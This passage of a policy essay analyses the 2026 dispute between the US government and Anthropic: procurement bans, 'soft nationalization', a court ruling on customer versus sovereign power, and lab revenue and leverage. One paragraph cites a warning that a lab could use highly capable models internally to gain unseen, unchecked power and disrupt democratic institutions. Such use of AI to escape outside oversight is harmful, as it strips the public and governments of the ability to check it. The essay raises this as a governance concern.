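Some writers see the government's purchases and bans as "soft nationalization," a way to control AI companies without owning them. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that the state is taking back its historic role as the gatekeeper of strategic technology. On this view, the exclusion of Anthropic confirmed that national security AI was already splitting off from commercial AI and following its own rules. Stix and colleagues mention soft nationalization only as a possibility, and add that someone would still have to govern how a lab uses its best models internally, whoever controlled the lab.

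Part of Grogan's argument depends on the labs being financially weak. He wrote in March 2026 that cheap open-weight models had undermined the labs' business and that their valuations could not last. A lab in that position would need government money and have to accept the conditions attached to it. But investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and at $965 billion in May, and its quarterly revenue has since reached $16.8 billion. The company became less dependent on federal contracts during the months when the government was excluding it from them. Grogan's separate point, that open weights give a government control without depending on a supplier, is more convincing.

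The revenue figures suggest that buying power alone cannot regulate a leading lab. Officials cannot expect a company to vet thousands of employees or rebuild its data centers for a contract worth 0.15% of its revenue. Purchases can still influence what a lab does for the government's own copy of a model, where changes are cheap. They may have more influence on smaller developers, or on SpaceX, which has more to lose.

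The revenue at stake does not easily explain why OpenAI and Google accepted the all-lawful-uses term. The defense agreement could supply only a small percentage of OpenAI's revenue, and an even smaller percentage of Google's. The labs may have agreed with the department, wanted a place in what could become a large market, or feared what happened to Anthropic. If fear was the reason, the government was relying on measures beyond purchasing, and the size of the contract would be a poor measure of the government's power.

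#### A customer's choice

The government has mostly described its treatment of Anthropic as an ordinary purchasing decision. This is a good defense of a decision to stop buying Claude, which even Lin left the department free to make.

She drew a line between the government's power as a customer and its power as a sovereign. Courts give officials more room when they act as a customer, for example by ending a contract with a company that has criticized them. Lin decided that the measures against Anthropic were an exercise of sovereign power, because they went far beyond ending contracts. (She added that Anthropic would have won even under the more lenient standard.)

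Anthropic's estimates give a rough idea of how far the government's measures went beyond a customer's decision to stop buying. Losing the defense agreement alone would have cost Anthropic up to $100 million a year. If the full set of measures would have cost $3 billion, the agreement accounts for only about 3% of that. Some of the rest is other agencies' own spending, and some contractors might have left Anthropic without any order, to stay on good terms with the Pentagon. But it would be odd to describe most of such a loss as one customer's choice. The export order doesn't fit that description at all, since it applied to sales in which the government was not the buyer.

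#### Labs with power over the government

A third group worries more about the labs' power than about the state's. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. In 2025, before that dispute, Stix and colleagues warned more broadly that a lab could use very capable models internally to gain power that nobody outside the lab can see or check, and so disrupt democratic institutions. They were not defending any particular government.

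There is decent evidence that the government depends on the labs more than they depend on its money. The department could not finish removing Claude in the six months it gave itself. When officials first relaxed the export order, federal agencies were among the first users to regain access to Mythos. A lab that earns less than 1% of its revenue from the government can easily give up that business, and the government may struggle to replace the lab.

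But a lab that can walk away may still have little influence. Anthropic kept its two bans but lost its place in the department, and the military bought models from labs that accepted its terms. In June, Anthropic thought the government was wrong about Fable but complied the same day. A lab can probably refuse to sell the government its next model, but continuing to sell that model to everyone else against the government's wishes would be much harder.
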